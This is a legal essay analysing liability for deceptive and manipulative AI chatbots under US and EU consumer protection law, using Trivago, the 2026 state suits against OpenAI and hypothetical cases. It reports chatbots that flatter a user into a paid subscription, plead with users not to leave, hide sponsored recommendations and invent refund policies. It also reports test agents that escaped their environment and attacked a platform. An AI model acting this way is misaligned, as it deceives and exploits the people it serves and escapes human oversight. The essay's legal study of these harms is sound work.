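A court can learn a lot about a company from an algorithm it designed, as the Australian litigation against Trivago shows. Trivago's website compares hotel prices from different booking sites. Its television advertisements promised to help people find their ideal hotel "for the best price". For each hotel, the site displayed one offer in large green type. In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago* (2020), the Federal Court of Australia found that 66.8 percent of listings had a cheaper offer than the one in green. The difference was often tiny, but in about 12 percent of listings the green offer cost over 10 percent more than the cheapest one.

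Trivago's algorithm scored each offer and put the highest-scoring one in the green position. The score depended heavily on the room price and on the fee the booking site would pay Trivago for each click. The expert witnesses disagreed about which mattered more. The regulator's expert, Mr Bajanov, modelled which offers had won. He attributed between 53 and 59 percent of the relative importance to the fee and at most 1 percent to the price. Trivago's expert, Professor Parkes, varied the inputs and measured how the winners changed. He attributed between 46 and 60 percent to the price and between 34 and 45 percent to the fee.

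Parkes explained the discrepancy with an example about apartments in his neighbourhood. Overpriced apartments attract no visitors, so landlords all charge about the same. A study of which apartments people chose might then find that natural light mattered far more than rent, even though nobody would consider an overpriced apartment. The judge did not choose between the experts, because their methods measured different things and the fee was very significant on either analysis. An algorithm's "weights" can support quite different conclusions about a company's priorities, depending on how an expert measures them.

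Other evidence was less ambiguous. When the green offer was not the cheapest, it had a higher fee than the cheapest offer 95.9 percent of the time. The algorithm did not factor in free breakfast, free cancellation or any other feature of the room, so Trivago could not say that it had picked more expensive offers for their quality. Parkes suggested that a high fee might indicate a better offer, but the judge refused to infer this because neither expert could see how booking sites decided what fee to pay.

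This was enough to show that the site misled people, which did not require proof of intent. When the court set the penalty two years later, in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), it found that Trivago had designed the algorithm intentionally, but only "in the sense of not accidental". The judge doubted that there was enough evidence for the regulator's further claims about the company's state of mind, and he could not reach a conclusion about the role of senior management. An employee's email showed that Trivago knew font sizes and colours affected users' behaviour, but a company can know this without wanting to mislead people.

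Trivago had to pay 44.7 million Australian dollars. It had argued for no more than 15 million, and the regulator for at least 90 million. The judge estimated that customers had overpaid by about 30 million. Bant's model might have supported a stronger finding about intent, because the ranking put more expensive offers first in most listings and the misleading conduct lasted nearly three years.

Because a chatbot has no visible weight labelled "fee", an investigator in the sponsored book case could follow Parkes's method by removing the publisher's payment and checking whether the assistant still recommends the novel. This resembles the tests of machine intent in the previous section. If the recommendation disappears, the payment caused it, but the investigator would still need emails, memos and witnesses to establish whether anyone at the firm wanted readers to think the advice was impartial.

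### Replacing intent with reasonable conduct

The approach Ayres and Balkin propose in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) would make much of this search for intent unnecessary. They argue that if liability depends on intention, a company could escape liability by using AI systems, which have no intentions. Their guiding principle is that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not lower anyone's duty of care.

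They recommend that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, they would require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use the program. A companion firm would then be liable if a reasonable firm would have tested farewells and removed the pleas, whatever its managers knew. To meet this standard for defamation by chatbots, they say developers should choose training material carefully, filter harmful output, test thoroughly and keep updating the system.

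Ayres and Balkin also explain why liability often depends on what a human speaker actually thought. In *Counterman v Colorado*, a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court required proof that the speaker understood the effect of his words, partly because fear of prosecution can silence lawful speech. A computer program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence, but the company that runs it can be. A developer that fears liability for every careless sentence may make its assistant refuse to answer useful questions, which would deprive users of information.

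Ayres and Balkin reply that listeners' interests do not normally lower the standard for speakers. Someone who knowingly defames a politician is liable even if the public wants to hear the story. But this example involves a deliberate falsehood, so it does little to show how strict the law should be about careless ones.

The presumption of intent is harder to defend than the duty of reasonable care. Tort law already treats a harm as intended when the actor knows it is substantially certain. But a foreseeable harm may be unlikely, and the actor may never have thought of it. Treating all foreseeable harms as intended would classify much ordinary carelessness as deliberate wrongdoing.

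### Five factors for treating AI conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay prefer to let courts decide case by case whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. The same conduct might count as intentional in tort but not in criminal law, and responsibility would always fall on people or companies. They propose five factors:

- **Autonomy and initiative:** the system chooses its own methods without real-time human control.
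- **Goal persistence:** it continues towards an objective and adapts to obstacles.
- **Inducement of reliance:** its designers made it likely to win trust or emotional attachment.
- **Opacity:** nobody can adequately explain or reconstruct its behaviour.
- **Deployment context:** it operates in a high-risk field or deals with vulnerable people, such as children.

Most of these factors would count against the firm in the goodbye case. The system pleaded without being instructed to, the firm designed the character to invite attachment, and probably nobody can say exactly why the system produced the plea. Persistence would depend on whether the system tried something else when a plea failed. Deployment context would matter more if the user were fifteen, as it did in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a tort suit over a teenager's death.

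Not all of the factors point to intent. Gervais and Nay argue that a wide gap between human instructions and a system's behaviour strengthens the case for treating that behaviour as legally significant. But the further the system departs from its instructions, the less likely it is that anyone at the firm wanted the result. Opacity is a reason to make the firm explain itself, or to draw conclusions against it if it cannot, but it does not make a system more purposeful. The vulnerability of users affects how careful a firm should be. Gervais and Nay accept that the factors justify attributing intent without proving that anything has intentions. They do not say how much weight each factor should carry, so two courts could easily reach opposite results on the same facts.

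Their reason for wanting a rule of this kind is persuasive. If courts treat what an AI system does as legally meaningless, everyone involved can blame the system's autonomy. They draw a comparison with animal law, under which courts can hold owners liable for dangerous tendencies they know about without having to decide what a dog intends. The argument is stronger for AI systems, because companies design them and set their goals.

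### Swindlers, careless firms and surprises

Objective standards may obscure an important moral difference. Suppose one firm writes a memo asking for its AI companion to make users feel guilty when they say goodbye, while another forgets to test how its companion responds to goodbyes, and users of both receive the same plea. A court that asks only whether each firm behaved reasonably will find against both and treat the deliberate manipulation as no worse than the carelessness. That may be fair for compensation, since the users' losses are the same, but it is less satisfactory as a judgement on the firms, because only one of them decided to exploit its users' feelings.

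Courts can preserve the difference between careless and deliberate firms by considering state of mind when they set penalties and by continuing to require scienter for fraud. Australian judges consider whether a breach was deliberate and whether senior managers were involved, although the Trivago case shows how hard this can be to prove. A duty of reasonable care is compatible with both practices, but a presumption of intent is not, because it would treat a careless firm as if it had acted deliberately.

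Requiring proof of knowledge rewards firms for not testing their systems, because testing creates records that a court can later use against them. The doctrine of wilful blindness does not fully solve this problem, since it covers only those who deliberately avoid the truth. A duty to carry out reasonable tests removes the advantage of not testing, which seems the best argument for making negligence sufficient for at least some remedies.

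The opposite worry is that imputed intent will punish firms for things nobody could have foreseen. How serious this is depends on how a court describes the risk. A sensible description is narrower than "the chatbot will say something harmful", which almost anyone can foresee, but broader than the exact sentence, which nobody can. For example, a court could ask whether the firm could foresee that training for session length would lead a companion chatbot to put emotional pressure on users who try to leave. A companion firm would struggle to call that a surprise after the 2025 audit by De Freitas and colleagues. A firm that released its product years earlier has a better excuse, and judges should be careful not to assume that what is obvious now was obvious then.

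Even if a harm was unforeseeable, a court could still order a firm to stop or to return its gains without finding that the firm intended anything. A bill that US Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner introduced in December 2023 took a middle course for securities violations involving AI. As Ayres and Balkin describe it, the bill would have removed the scienter requirement but excused anyone who had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation.

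### When one company builds the model and another uses it

Suppose the companion firm rents a general-purpose model and instructs it to keep users engaged. The developer didn't choose engagement as a goal, and the companion firm didn't train the model, so each can truthfully say that the plea depended on the other. In KnownLieBench, false claims depended on the model as well as the prompt, which suggests that both may be right.

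Gervais and Nay, like Lange, would divide responsibility according to what each party decides. Deployers would answer for the safeguards and for who can use the system, and a company that builds the model into a larger product would answer for how it does so. Ayres and Balkin similarly compare the companies that train, fine-tune and offer a model to the companies that jointly produce a finished consumer product. This approach works well for asking whether each company took reasonable care, but it is less helpful for proving knowledge, because the developer may have the test results while the deployer receives the complaints.

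Bant suggests one way to connect them in a 2025 article. She argues that a group of companies, or a looser network of independent ones, can operate as a single coordinated system that reveals a state of mind, usually the parent company's. This could apply to a developer and a companion firm that share revenue and user data and adjust the model together. Her argument fits poorly if a shop merely subscribes to a standard chatbot.

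The false refund case is of that simpler kind. The shop knew its own refund policy and could have checked the chatbot's answers against it. The developer was better placed to know how often its model invents policies, and could have warned the shop. But Ayres and Balkin would not let a warning excuse careless design, so the developer might still share the blame if a reasonable change to the product would have prevented the error.

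## Consumer protection law in the United States

Under American consumer protection law, whether a business practice is illegal depends mainly on how it affects buyers, so a firm can break the law without meaning to mislead anyone. The customer who bought the headphones, for example, would not usually have to prove what the shop or the developer knew about the false refund policy. The main federal provision is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it in most industries, and every state has a similar statute.

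### Deceptive and unfair practices

Under FTC policy, as cited in *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025), a practice is deceptive if it misleads or is likely to mislead a consumer, the consumer's interpretation is reasonable in the circumstances, and the misleading point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what a consumer chooses or does. (UDAP stands for unfair and deceptive acts or practices.) The FTC presumes that a firm's express claims about its product are material, because the firm would be unlikely to make them otherwise.

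The reasonableness requirement gives buyers some responsibility for themselves. *Consumer Rights and Algorithms* (Dickinson, 2025) says that sellers must deal honestly while buyers look out for their own interests. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, when a firm aims a practice at a particular group, such as children or the seriously ill, the agency asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. This could matter for a companion app that advertises to lonely people.

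To be unfair, a practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits to consumers or competition. It need not mislead anyone. Gillis and colleagues note that the injury is typically financial but can include unwarranted risks to health and safety. If consumers make a free and informed choice that harms them, the practice is not unfair.

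Neither test mentions the firm's state of mind. *The Luring Test*, a blog post by FTC staff attorney Atleson, warns companies about AI tools that steer people into harmful decisions "deliberately or not". Atleson wrote that manipulation can be deceptive or unfair when it leads people to act against their own goals, which is close to Noggle's view that manipulation works by inducing mistakes. However, a staff attorney's blog post does not bind the FTC or the courts.

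What a firm knew becomes important when the FTC seeks money. The agency generally cannot fine a firm for a first violation of section 5. To obtain civil penalties, it must show that the firm broke an earlier order, violated a specific FTC rule with actual or implied knowledge, or repeated a practice that it knew the agency had already ruled unlawful. Refunds have also been harder to obtain since the Supreme Court ended the agency's usual way of getting them in *AMG Capital Management v FTC* (2021). One remaining way requires proof that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent. In the goodbye case, the FTC might get an order to stop the pleas without any evidence about the managers, but it would want their test results and emails before asking for money.

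### State statutes and who can sue

Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act, but nearly every state lets them sue under its own statute. Gillis and colleagues explain that state attorneys general can typically seek injunctions, civil penalties and restitution. Many states also let successful consumers recover their lawyers' fees, and some set minimum damages. Without these provisions, few people would sue over a small purchase such as a pair of headphones.

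Consumers' rights to sue under state consumer protection statutes vary a good deal. Five states do not allow consumers to recover lawyers' fees, two make unsuccessful consumers pay the defendant's, and Mississippi has so many restrictions that private suits are almost impossible. Twenty-one states exempt insurance companies. A few statutes also require proof of the trader's state of mind. Colorado's, for example, requires a trader to have acted knowingly or recklessly.

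Florida's statute defines unfair practices more broadly than federal law does. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI quotes a definition under which a practice is unfair if it offends established public policy and is immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious. A practice could therefore be unfair without causing substantial injury. The FTC once used a similar test, but in 1994 Congress required the agency to show substantial injury. The Florida Attorney General argues that OpenAI's practices are unfair under both the broad definition and the three-part test.

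Florida also allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each "willful" violation, but its statute treats a violation as willful if the firm "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The previous section would call this negligence. A firm that never thought of testing its chatbot's farewells could therefore face the same maximum penalty as one that deliberately designed them to make users feel guilty. If a court counted each misled user as a separate violation, the total could be very large.

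### Ashley Madison and simulated affection

The FTC had dealt with simulated affection long before companion chatbots became popular. In December 2016, together with thirteen states and the District of Columbia, it settled a case against the operators of Ashley Madison, a dating website for people seeking affairs. The FTC alleged that until August 2014 the site had attracted customers with fake profiles of women. Anyone could join for free, but only paying users could send messages, so a man could end up paying to reply to a fake profile. The case also covered the site's poor data security, which came to light after a breach exposed the details of 36 million users. The operators paid about $1.6 million, a fraction of the full judgment.

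The theory easily fits the test for deception. A profile and a friendly message imply that a real woman is interested, a reasonable man would believe it, and the belief affects whether he pays. The FTC did not need to show that anyone had fallen in love or suffered on learning the truth. It had brought a similar case in 2014 against JDI Dating, whose computer-generated "Virtual Cupids" sent romantic messages that new users had to pay to answer. An app that passed off an AI character as a person to sell subscriptions would be doing much the same thing.

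Most companion apps tell users that the character is an AI, which weakens the comparison with Ashley Madison. Their users do not falsely believe that a human is waiting for a reply. Any deception would concern whether the character has feelings or why it expresses them. Ashley Madison's fake profiles were also a deliberate business practice, so the case did not test how the law applies to messages that no employee chose. The operators settled, so no judge decided whether the FTC's theory was right.

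### The government cases of 2026

Governments brought a series of cases against AI companies in 2026, most of which combine two claims. The first is that the firm misdescribed its product, for instance by advertising a chatbot as safe for teenagers when it was not. The second is that the product itself misleads or manipulates people. The second claim raises problems about intent and attribution that the first largely avoids, because people at the firm write or approve its advertisements, while nobody may have written or approved a particular chatbot reply.

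| Case | Alleged misdescription | Alleged misleading or manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Florida's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman (1 June) | OpenAI called ChatGPT safe, capable and adequately tested | ChatGPT feigns human feelings and flatters users to prolong conversations |
| Suits by eight states against OpenAI (14 October) | OpenAI misled people about safety testing | ChatGPT feigns compassion and discourages some teenagers from confiding in adults |
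| California's suit against OpenAI (16 November) | OpenAI misled customers and the public about how it contains experimental models | Not part of the complaint's introductory summary |
| FTC inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI (since the summer) | No charges, but the agency has asked for marketing materials | No charges, but the agency has asked about safeguards |

#### Florida

The Florida Attorney General's misdescription claim contrasts OpenAI's marketing with evidence of ChatGPT's mistakes. OpenAI promoted ChatGPT for managing health care and running a large farm, and told parents that it "helps keep teens safe by default". According to the complaint, these advertisements did not mention that ChatGPT can give false information. The complaint cites a study by public broadcasters that found errors in about 45 percent of answers about the news, but the study covered several companies' chatbots,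 not only ChatGPT.

The Florida Attorney General makes a more unusual claim about the product, alleging that ChatGPT falsely presents itself as having human characteristics by using first-person pronouns and emotional language. The pronouns alone seem a weak basis for a deception claim, because few adults would conclude from the word "I" that they were talking to a person. The state anticipates this objection in its complaint, suggesting that some users know ChatGPT is a machine but think it is aware. That mistake is more plausible, but the state would have to show that it is reasonable and that it affects what users do.

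The complaint's best example of harm is Allan Brooks, a man without a high school diploma who talked to ChatGPT about mathematics. ChatGPT told him that he was close to a major discovery and would need a paid subscription to develop it fully. He upgraded immediately. When he asked whether it was role-playing, it assured him it was not. A former OpenAI safety researcher who examined the logs found that ChatGPT had agreed with him in 86 percent of its messages and flattered him in 91 percent. Like the men on Ashley Madison, Brooks paid because of a false statement. OpenAI could argue that a reasonable person would not have believed such extravagant praise, although Brooks did ask whether it was true.

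The Florida Attorney General says that OpenAI designed ChatGPT's flattery to draw users into longer conversations. OpenAI says the flattery in its withdrawn 2025 update was an unwanted result of rewarding the model for users' approval. Florida can prove a deceptive practice without settling this disagreement, and to obtain penalties it need only show that OpenAI should have known its conduct was deceptive.

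Some of the complaint's evidence of injury is also open to dispute. It cites a four-week study from the MIT Media Lab in which people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and socialised less, but this may be because lonely people use it more. It also cites a study in which 23 percent of teenagers who used AI chatbots said they had felt manipulated or pressured. This finding is more relevant, but it measures how teenagers felt about chatbots in general, not what ChatGPT did.

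#### The eight states

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. The title of the Arizona Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, leads with the claim that OpenAI deceived people about ChatGPT's safety. Nebraska relies on two general consumer protection statutes and a newer one on online design for children, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026).

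AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the states also accuse ChatGPT of pretending to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. This resembles the goodbye case, because a chatbot that isolates a teenager may keep more of her attention.

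OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve them. It said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend less than fifteen minutes a day on it on average. That average could include a small group who spend hours on it, the users who most concern the states. OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers in August, and the states' allegations may all predate it. The states doubt that the new version is safer. Even if it is, that would matter mainly for whether a court should order further changes, because states can seek penalties for past conduct.

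Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

#### California

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured customers and the public that it tested such models securely and monitored them closely, even though it knew its safeguards were inadequate. The state is suing under its unfair competition law and for public nuisance, a wrong against the community.

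The allegations concern what the company said, so the case may do little to clarify when a chatbot's own replies are deceptive. It could still show how courts treat a firm's general promises about safety. A firm can call a vague statement that safety is "core to our mission" an aspiration, but a court can check whether researchers constantly monitored a test as the firm claimed.

When the October suits made similar allegations about runaway agents, OpenAI said it was reviewing such incidents and had found nothing close to the one in July. The California Attorney General says the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than eighty times during testing. Both statements could be true if most of the incidents were minor.

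#### The FTC

In October, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI about possible consumer protection violations, as part of an investigation it began in the summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It has not accused either company of breaking the law. Each set of demands is fifty pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in the design of its models.

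An earlier FTC inquiry is more relevant to the goodbye case. In September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain, among other things, how they evaluate the safety of chatbots "when acting as companions" (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). The inquiry is a study, but the FTC can use what it learns to open investigations or support existing ones (Claims Journal, 2025). If a company has tested how its characters respond to goodbyes, the study could give the agency the records it would need to prove knowledge.

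As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether OpenAI broke the law in any of the state cases. A decision may take a long time, because large consumer protection cases often end in settlements. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add safety measures for children to settle claims by nearly every state over social media addiction. A settlement of that size changes how companies behave, but it doesn't produce a ruling that judges can apply in later chatbot cases.

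### The false refund case

The chatbot in the false refund case made an express, false claim about the shop's policy. Most customers would believe what a shop's official chatbot told them about refunds, and the answer affected whether this customer bought the headphones. All three elements of deception are present, and it doesn't matter that the chatbot had no motive or that nobody at the shop knew what it had said.

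The shop might point to a notice under the chat window warning that the AI can make mistakes, but this is unlikely to be enough. The FTC considers the overall impression a practice gives, and fine print does not generally correct a clear false statement, such as the chatbot's confident answer to the customer's specific question. A shop that wanted to rely on a warning would do better to have the chatbot link to the written policy whenever someone asks about refunds.

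Her main difficulty is practical, because the FTC and the state attorneys general have limited staff and usually look for a pattern. They would be much more interested if the chatbot had invented the same policy for thousands of people. Most state statutes let her sue on her own, and the prospect of recovering her lawyer's fees makes this more realistic. But the shop could end the dispute cheaply by refunding the headphones, and might then leave the chatbot as it is.

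### The sponsored book case

Atleson's post addresses the sponsored book case almost directly. He wrote that people should know if an AI product is steering them towards something because of a commercial relationship, and that its output should clearly separate paid content from the rest. The FTC applies a similar principle to social media influencers, who must disclose payments and free products from the brands they recommend. A reader who asks for a novel can reasonably assume the assistant is recommending one for her benefit, so she is likely to be misled if it doesn't disclose the payment.

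The firm's best defence is that the payment was not material, since labels made no significant difference in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues. This argument is not very strong, because information is material if it is likely to affect consumers' choices, even if it does not change most of them.

The same finding is more troubling for disclosure as a remedy. If the assistant clearly labels the novel as sponsored, it probably no longer deceives the reader about the payment, but she may be just as likely to buy it. Dickinson objects that broad rules against manipulation cover truthful but especially persuasive offers that regulators think consumers ought to decline. Someone who shares his view of the law would accept that the label may not change what the reader buys, because she has seen it and is free to be persuaded.

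But if the assistant also describes the rival novels unfairly, that could be a second deception, which the label would not cure.

The FTC assumes that consumers are injured when a deception changes their choice, even if the product is perfectly good. But a private plaintiff often has to show that she lost something, which would be difficult for a reader who enjoyed the novel and paid the normal price.

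### The goodbye case

The law fits the goodbye case least well. To call the plea deceptive, a regulator would have to identify a claim in it, and the obvious candidate is that the character will be lonely. The firm would answer that reasonable adults understand this as part of a story. That answer would be weaker if the firm advertised that its characters really care about their users, or if the user were a child. The plea is at least likely to be material, since it is meant to affect whether the user stays.

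An unfairness claim looks more promising because it does not require a false belief, but the regulator must prove substantial injury, and the woman lost twenty minutes. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC warned that emotional impact alone would not ordinarily be enough, but accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial. The agency could therefore add up the time lost by millions of users. The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues provide limited evidence of substantial injury, because most of the tactics kept people for less than an extra minute. Evidence that the pleas made users lose sleep, worsened compulsive use or led them to buy subscriptions would be much stronger.

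The FTC would also have to show that she could not reasonably have avoided the injury, even though she could have closed the app. The Florida Attorney General argues that users cannot avoid ChatGPT's harms because OpenAI does not make the public aware of them. This implies that a clear warning might defeat the claim. But knowing about a guilt trip does not always make it easy to resist, as the example of Janice and her father showed. A warning would protect a casual user better than someone who depends on the character, and it would do little for a child.

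The final element, countervailing benefits, favours the regulator if it defines the practice narrowly, as pleading with people to stay after they have said goodbye. The firm would then have to show what users gain from the pleas themselves, and the wellness app Flourish apparently works without them. If the practice were defined more broadly to cover companion apps as a whole, the enjoyment many people get from them might outweigh a good deal of lost time.

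### The free speech defence

The First Amendment gives AI companies only a weak defence for their chatbots' ordinary sales talk. Since *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court has treated commercial speech as protected only if it is not misleading, so a state can punish a company whose chatbot misstates its refund policy or makes false claims about safety testing. States can also usually require a business to disclose plain facts, such as a publisher's payment for a recommendation.

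The goodbye case is harder because a companion chatbot's lines resemble fiction. A state could not forbid a novelist to write a character who begs the reader not to close the book, and the firm would say its character does the same thing. The comparison is imperfect because a novel does not respond when the reader tries to leave, and no publisher adjusts it overnight to hold her longer. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a private injury suit, a federal judge declined in May 2025 to hold at an early stage that a companion chatbot's output was speech, which left the question open.

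The outcome may depend on which order a regulator seeks. A court might well strike down a ban on characters that express sadness, because it would restrict stories that users have requested. An order to stop rewarding the system for the extra minutes users stay after saying goodbye would still allow sad characters. The firm could object that this order also affects what the system says, but the order would target a business method rather than an idea or emotion.

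### Are the existing statutes broad enough?

Supporters of the state suits think existing laws are mostly sufficient. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, argues in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that "No law has an AI exemption". Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes an earlier Kentucky suit as a template that other states can adapt to their own statutes. The general wording of these laws helps because legislators could not have listed every trick in advance. Gillis and colleagues credit the broad mandate of state statutes with letting officials and consumers respond quickly to new kinds of fraud.

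General wording also makes the law hard to predict. When Gillis and colleagues tried to apply the unfairness test to lending algorithms, they found no settled answer to what counts as a substantial injury or when consumers can reasonably avoid one. Dickinson worries that vague rules make companies less willing to experiment with new designs. A company that offers AI companions and wants to obey the law cannot easily tell whether a character may say "I'll miss you", and it may learn the answer only after a state has sued.

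The argument from breadth is convincing where a chatbot's false statement leads to a purchase, reasonably convincing where a firm hides a payment, and much less convincing where a user loses time or feels betrayed. The changed companion case shows this gap most clearly, because the firm may have said nothing false and its terms allowed the change. Florida's statute also prohibits unconscionable practices, but the definition that the Florida Attorney General cites requires both a lack of meaningful choice and terms unreasonably favourable to the company. A court may not consider a company's right to update its software unreasonable.

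One federal law, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, does address trust. It prohibits "abusive" practices, which include taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer's reasonable reliance on a company to act in her interests. This standard would fit an assistant that exploits its reputation for impartial advice better than either of the section 5 tests. But it applies only to consumer financial products and services, so it could cover an AI adviser that secretly favoured one lender's loans but not one that secretly favoured one publisher's novels. Few states have a similar rule, though some have begun to fill the gap for AI companions with statutes written specifically for chatbots.

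## Consumer protection law in the European Union

EU consumer law has a separate test for pressure. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which member states apply through their national laws, bans aggressive practices as well as misleading ones. Section 5 of the FTC Act has no such test, so an American regulator has to present the goodbye case as deception or substantial injury. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned some manipulative AI systems. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission published a draft Digital Fairness Act that would replace the Directive, which remains in force for now.

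### Misleading and aggressive practices

The Directive applies before, during and after a transaction. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the Directive binds any trader who targets consumers in the EU, wherever the trader is based. An American AI companion company with users in Spain must therefore comply.

A practice is misleading if it gives consumers false information, or if it is likely to deceive the average consumer even though the information is correct. The deception must concern a listed subject, such as the price, the trader's commitments, the buyer's rights or the motives for the practice. Traders can also mislead by omission, for example by leaving out information that the average consumer needs or hiding a commercial purpose that isn't clear from the context.

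A practice is aggressive if it significantly impairs the consumer's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over a consumer to pressure her, with or without force, in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision. This is close to what some philosophers call manipulation by pressure.

Both kinds of practice are unlawful only if they are likely to make the consumer take a "transactional decision", such as buying or keeping a product, that she would not otherwise have taken. The Directive also blacklists some practices that are always unfair, without proof of any effect on consumers. One of them is telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if she does not buy. EU law therefore already bans one kind of guilt trip outright, but only when the trader is trying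 to sell something.

EU law treats the average consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and careful. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, accepted that cognitive biases may impair even this consumer's decisions. If a trader could foresee that a practice would affect only an identifiable group who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, courts consider the average member of that group instead.

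### The false refund case

In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), the Court of Justice decided a case much like the false refund. A subscriber to a Hungarian cable company wanted to cancel when his paid period ended, so he asked which dates his last bill covered. The company gave him the wrong end date. He cancelled from that date, and the company then demanded more money. The consumer authority fined it 25,000 forints, less than 100 euros. The company argued that a single clerical mistake was not a commercial practice.

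The Court disagreed. It held that false information can be a misleading practice even if a trader gives it to only one consumer and doesn't mean to mislead him. It also didn't matter that the extra cost was small or that he could have found the correct date himself. The Court reasoned that if the law required several victims, a consumer would have to prove that the company had misled other people, which is extremely difficult. Authorities can still consider intent and the size of the loss when they decide on a penalty.

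The ruling concerned a company's own reply, but the same reasoning should apply to a shop's chatbot, because a shop that lets a chatbot answer questions on its website is also communicating with its customers. The chatbot gave one customer a false answer about the shop's commitments, and she bought the headphones because of it. The shop cannot defend itself by saying that nobody wrote the answer, or that the correct policy was on another page.

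She may need this argument less than an American customer would, because people who buy goods online in the EU can generally withdraw from the purchase within fourteen days of delivery without giving a reason. An exception covers some sealed hygiene products, but in 2019 the Court refused to apply it to a mattress whose protective film the buyer had removed, so it probably does not cover most headphones. The chatbot's false promise of thirty days would then matter mainly if she tried to return them in the third or fourth week. Since 2022, member states have also had to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to remedies such as compensation or ending the contract.

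### The sponsored book case

An assistant that recommends a novel without mentioning the publisher's payment probably misleads by omission, because it hides a commercial purpose. It may be simpler to rely on the blacklist, which since a 2019 amendment has included giving consumers search results without clearly disclosing that someone paid to have a product included or ranked higher. A court would have to decide whether a recommendation in a chat is a search result. It could reasonably decide that it is, since the reader asked for a novel and the assistant selected one from many.

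Blacklisted practices are unfair whether or not they change anyone's decision. A firm therefore could not defend itself by citing the finding by Salvi and colleagues that labels made no significant difference to readers' choices.

### Is staying in a chat a transactional decision?

In the goodbye case, the woman doesn't buy anything but decides to stay for another twenty minutes. The Directive covers the plea only if her decision to stay is a transactional decision. The Court of Justice has interpreted the term broadly. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), it held that a decision to enter a shop can qualify because it is directly related to a possible purchase. In its 2021 guidance, the Commission added decisions to continue using an online service, for example by scrolling through a feed.

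The proposed Digital Fairness Act would put this in the law itself. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, describe the new wording as a clarification that draws on existing interpretations. However, according to an account published by BHRRC, an organisation that tracks companies' human rights records, officials were considering "broadening" the definition in early 2025. An AI companion company could quote that word to argue that the present Directive does not cover time spent in a chat. The 2021 guidance is a fairly good answer to that argument, but it does not bind courts.

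Even if staying counts, a regulator has to show that the plea was aggressive. In *Orange Polska* (2019), the phone company Orange sent couriers to customers' homes with contracts to sign on the spot. The Court held that this was not aggressive in itself, but could become so if the courier put pressure on the customer, for example by saying that his employer might give him a bad evaluation if she did not sign. Such a remark appeals to sympathy, as the character's plea does.

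Courts consider the timing and persistence of a practice, so a companion character that pleads with a user repeatedly, or late in the evening, is easier to condemn than one that says once that it will be lonely. A firm has a reasonable defence for a single plea. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, most people who answered one simply repeated that they wanted to leave, so it did not obviously impair their freedom of choice. But the firm's power over a user may depend on an attachment that has formed over months.

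### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act prohibits companies from supplying or using AI systems that manipulate people in certain harmful ways. The prohibition applies only if the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. She must also take a decision that she would not otherwise have taken, and this must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her or someone else.

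#### Techniques and intent

In the narrow sense, a subliminal technique uses something a person cannot consciously perceive, such as an image flashed too quickly to notice. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023) prefer a broader definition that also covers cases where a person is unlikely to know how an influence works or how it affects their decisions. The plea might qualify under that definition, but so might much ordinary advertising.

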